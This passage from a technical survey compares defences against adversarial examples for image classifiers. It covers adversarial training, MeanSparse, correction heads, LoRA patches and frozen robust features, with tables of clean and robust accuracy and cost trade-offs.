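| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large WideResNet | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 |
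| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The first network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its training used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training image first goes through an attack. With the usual ten-step attack, one training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

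*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method called AdvXL. The largest network trained with it has about a billion weights. Most of that network's training used shrunken images and two-step attacks, and a short phase afterward used full-size images and three-step attacks. Training still took about 15 times as much computation as the previous ImageNet record.

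Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson's group predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. They estimate that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. Today, even full retraining leaves about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images open to attack.

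MeanSparse is an add-on to a frozen network, but a very different one from a correction head. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert a small operator before every activation function. The operator replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. It needs access to the inside of the network, and the designers apply it to networks that have already had adversarial training. It added 1.6 points to the CIFAR-10 record and 2.6 to the one on ImageNet. (The operator's gradient is zero wherever it replaces a value, so an adaptive attacker should skip it when computing gradients.)

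A defender can do much better than a small head without a record-breaking model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes new measurements of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images. A vision transformer with only 23 million weights had 73.4% accuracy on clean images and 49.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On average, the robust models in Bunzel's survey scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The comparison is rougher for the two CIFAR datasets, where Bunzel often had to use a related architecture. MixedNUTS, the mixture by Bai and colleagues, was the robust CIFAR-10 model that came closest to the best ordinary one.

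A small head doesn't always preserve clean accuracy either. The WideResNet with MeanSparse has higher clean and robust accuracy than both of Wang and Diao's noisy versions.

### Which layers carry the robustness

A normally trained network has almost no adversarial robustness for a correction head to build on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 0.1 for nearly all models without adversarial training. The best-known experiments on freezing are in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah et al., 2019).

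They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer to classify CIFAR images. They did this once with an ordinary ResNet-50 and once with an adversarially trained one. For comparison, they also trained the whole network adversarially on CIFAR. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 5/255, in percent:

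| what they trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| last layer, on ordinary features | 90.49 / 0.01 | 72.84 / 0.05 |
| last layer, on robust features | 88.33 / 22.66 | 68.88 / 15.21 |
| whole network, adversarially | – / 53.11 | – / 29.54 |

Both new last layers were trained only on clean images, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the frozen features. The robust features kept much of their robustness on a new task, but clean accuracy was two to four points lower. Training the whole network roughly doubled the robust accuracy again.

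Shafahi's group also tried larger heads on the ordinary features. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% with no hidden layers to 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. They suspected vanishing gradients and switched to the Carlini-Wagner loss, which doesn't saturate when the classifier is very confident, and accuracy fell to 0.00%. Wang and Diao saw a similar pattern when adding heads raised accuracy under a gradient attack.

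These heads were trained on clean images, and adversarially training only the last layers might work better. Wang and Diao's TRADES-trained heads did badly, but their only input was ten logits. A head that takes the last hidden layer as input has more information, but Shafahi and colleagues don't report adversarially training one on ordinary features.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took a 17-block network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, reset its last few blocks, and retrained those blocks on clean images. Robustness didn't fall and even rose slightly, but it dropped suddenly when they retrained more of the network. This suggests that most of the robustness is in the earlier layers, which a correction head can't change.

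Freezing is not the only way to keep robust features. In another experiment, they moved a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and let all the weights change, but added a penalty for moving the features away from the original robust ones. The results at a budget of 8/255, in percent:

| penalty weight | clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| features frozen | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
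| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |

With a penalty of 0.005, the network gained seven points of clean accuracy and kept its robustness, but with almost no penalty it lost its robustness. A customer whose vendor supplies a robust model has a good reason to leave it unchanged, since ordinary fine-tuning on clean images can destroy that robustness.

### Changing part of the network

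Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between a head and full retraining. It leaves each weight matrix W on file and adds a small trained correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

A 768 by 768 weight matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-8 correction to it, stored as two smaller matrices, has only 12,288. Unlike a head on the output, this correction changes what the inner layers compute, so it can in principle repair the features. The defender needs access to the model's weights to use it, but can remove it at any time.

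*Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA as a "security patch" for two vision transformers that classify traffic signs. The patches have 99.7% fewer trainable weights than the full model and train up to 15 times faster. They raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 24.09%. Neddo and colleagues also tried adversarial fine-tuning with some layers frozen. Freezing fewer layers gave better accuracy under attack but took longer to train.

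Their results probably overstate the robustness because, like Li and colleagues, they attacked only the unpatched model. The study supports the conclusion that training more layers gives higher accuracy on these attacks, but it can't show how much true robustness each extra layer restores. None of the studies described here measured that under an adaptive attack.

Unfreezing more of a model can reduce performance, depending on which parts change. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Training only the image network worked best. Training the text network too reduced performance significantly, probably because the attacked images never pass through it and the training distorted it for no benefit.

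During its long training phase on web images, AdvXL trained only the image network and used a frozen CLIP text network to produce the scores. A correction-head defense does the reverse. It freezes the image network and trains what comes after it.

Choosing a larger frozen model doesn't seem to help either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested small trained add-ons on three sizes of DINOv2, a public image model. The larger versions did worse under PGD attacks than the smallest, which has 22 million weights. The task was to spot defects in products, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classification.

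### An unchanged public model is a known target

If the base model is public, leaving it unchanged also gives the attacker an accurate copy of most of the defended system. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, tested attacks on models built on public pre-trained networks, across 20,000 combinations of network, dataset, tuning method and attack. An attack that used only the shared public network was more effective than black-box attacks and nearly as effective as white-box ones.

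Many of those models had some tuning after the download. A correction head changes even less, so a model defended this way should be at least as exposed. The transfer attacks on skeleton classifiers fit this, since recordings made without the heads usually fooled the defended models too. Retraining makes the attacker's copy less accurate, but doesn't eliminate the risk.

### Running costs and upkeep

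A small head takes little compute to run, but other add-ons can take far more than the base model. Retraining takes a lot of compute once and then adds none to each prediction.

| defence | work per prediction | when the base model changes |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial retraining | one pass | repeat the retraining |
| logit-only head | one pass and a few small matrix multiplications | retrain the head |
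| MixedNUTS | one pass through each of two large networks | check clean accuracy |
| ALU with a VAE | two passes and up to 200 adjustment steps, about 24 times as long | reset the threshold |
| anti-adversary layer | about eight times as long | nothing to retrain |
| diffusion denoiser with voting | ten passes or more, and up to 100,000 for a certificate | compute new certificates |

Model updates matter most to customers of a vendor. A logit-only head learns what particular score patterns mean for one model. A new version may scale its scores differently or respond to attacks through different classes, and then the head's corrections can be wrong even on clean inputs. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. If a filter's scores shift that often, a head trained on last month's scores may never be up to date. A customer can at least detect silent updates by sending the same inputs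 every day and comparing the scores.

MixedNUTS avoids most of this. Its four parameters depend only on the robust network, and its worst-case bound holds for any base model. The vendor can therefore replace the base model without weakening the guarantee, although clean accuracy will depend on the quality of the new one.

Add-ons can also make the reported confidence less useful. Suppose MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 has a robust network that can't decide and gives each class 1%. The base model's choice then gets

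0.014 + 0.986 · 0.01 = 2.4%

The base model is right on about 91% of clean images, so its choice is probably correct far more often than the reported confidence of 2.4% implies. The defender can fix this without changing the predictions by measuring, on labelled images, how often the system is right at each confidence level and reporting that number instead. The defender has to repeat the measurement after every update.

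### What an unchanged model keeps

Wang and Diao say they aim for a cost-effective defence rather than the most robust one possible. Their case for leaving the model unchanged has several parts, some stronger than others.

The clean accuracy argument for leaving the base model unchanged is fairly strong. Standard correction heads lose 1.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an average loss of 7.6 points for adversarial training. A head that never changes the predicted class loses no accuracy.

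If one image network feeds a classifier, a search engine and a duplicate detector, a correction head on the classifier doesn't disturb the other two tasks, but it doesn't protect them either. Shafahi's results suggest that making the shared features robust would give some protection to every task that uses them.

A defender who freezes the base model doesn't need its original training data, which the owner may be unable to share for security or ethical reasons. This advantage is limited because a trained head needs labelled examples of its own. With few examples, however, freezing can be the better choice. Shafahi's group found that, on subsets of CIFAR-100 with very little data per class, a new last layer on frozen robust features beat adversarial training of the whole network on both clean and attacked images. Training only the last layer was also about three times faster than adversarial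 fine-tuning. This approach requires a robust network to start from.

Earlier tests and approvals remain valid for the base model, but not automatically for the defended system. Suppose a hospital has tested a diagnostic model on 10,000 scans and then adds a correction head. If the head can change each class score by at most c, every scan whose top two scores differ by more than 2c keeps its diagnosis, so the hospital only has to review the rest. If the changes are uncapped, it has to run the whole test again. If the hospital also relied on the reported probabilities, it has to check those whether or not the head is capped.

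Finally, the hospital can remove the head within minutes if it causes trouble. It can undo retraining just as quickly if it has kept the old weights, so this advantage matters mainly when the vendor controls the model.

### How common attacks must be to justify the loss

If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model in MixedNUTS has 98.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the best adversarially trained network has 93.6% and 75.28%. The two are equally accurate overall when about 6% of inputs are attacked, and the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes when the share is lower. This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, but attackers choose the ones that benefit them. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even point falls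 to about 0.65%.

A photo-sorting app probably faces few attacks, so its owner loses little by leaving the base model unchanged. The owner of a spam filter loses much more, because spammers constantly try to get past it.

Leaving the base model unchanged loses the most robustness against white-box attackers, and against transfer attackers when the base model is public. Small heads repair few errors in either case. A defender who can't change the base model can still recover most of the lost robustness by running a robust network beside it. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, MixedNUTS came within 1.4 points of its robust network's accuracy, and its clean accuracy was higher. Most of the loss therefore comes from having no robust features in the system, which the defender can add without changing the base model.

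A head that keeps the predicted class gives no protection against attackers who use only the label, so the full loss from leaving the base model unchanged remains. The trade is better when the model is secret, the service has to return scores, and attackers can send only a few hundred queries, because altered scores can then slow their search.
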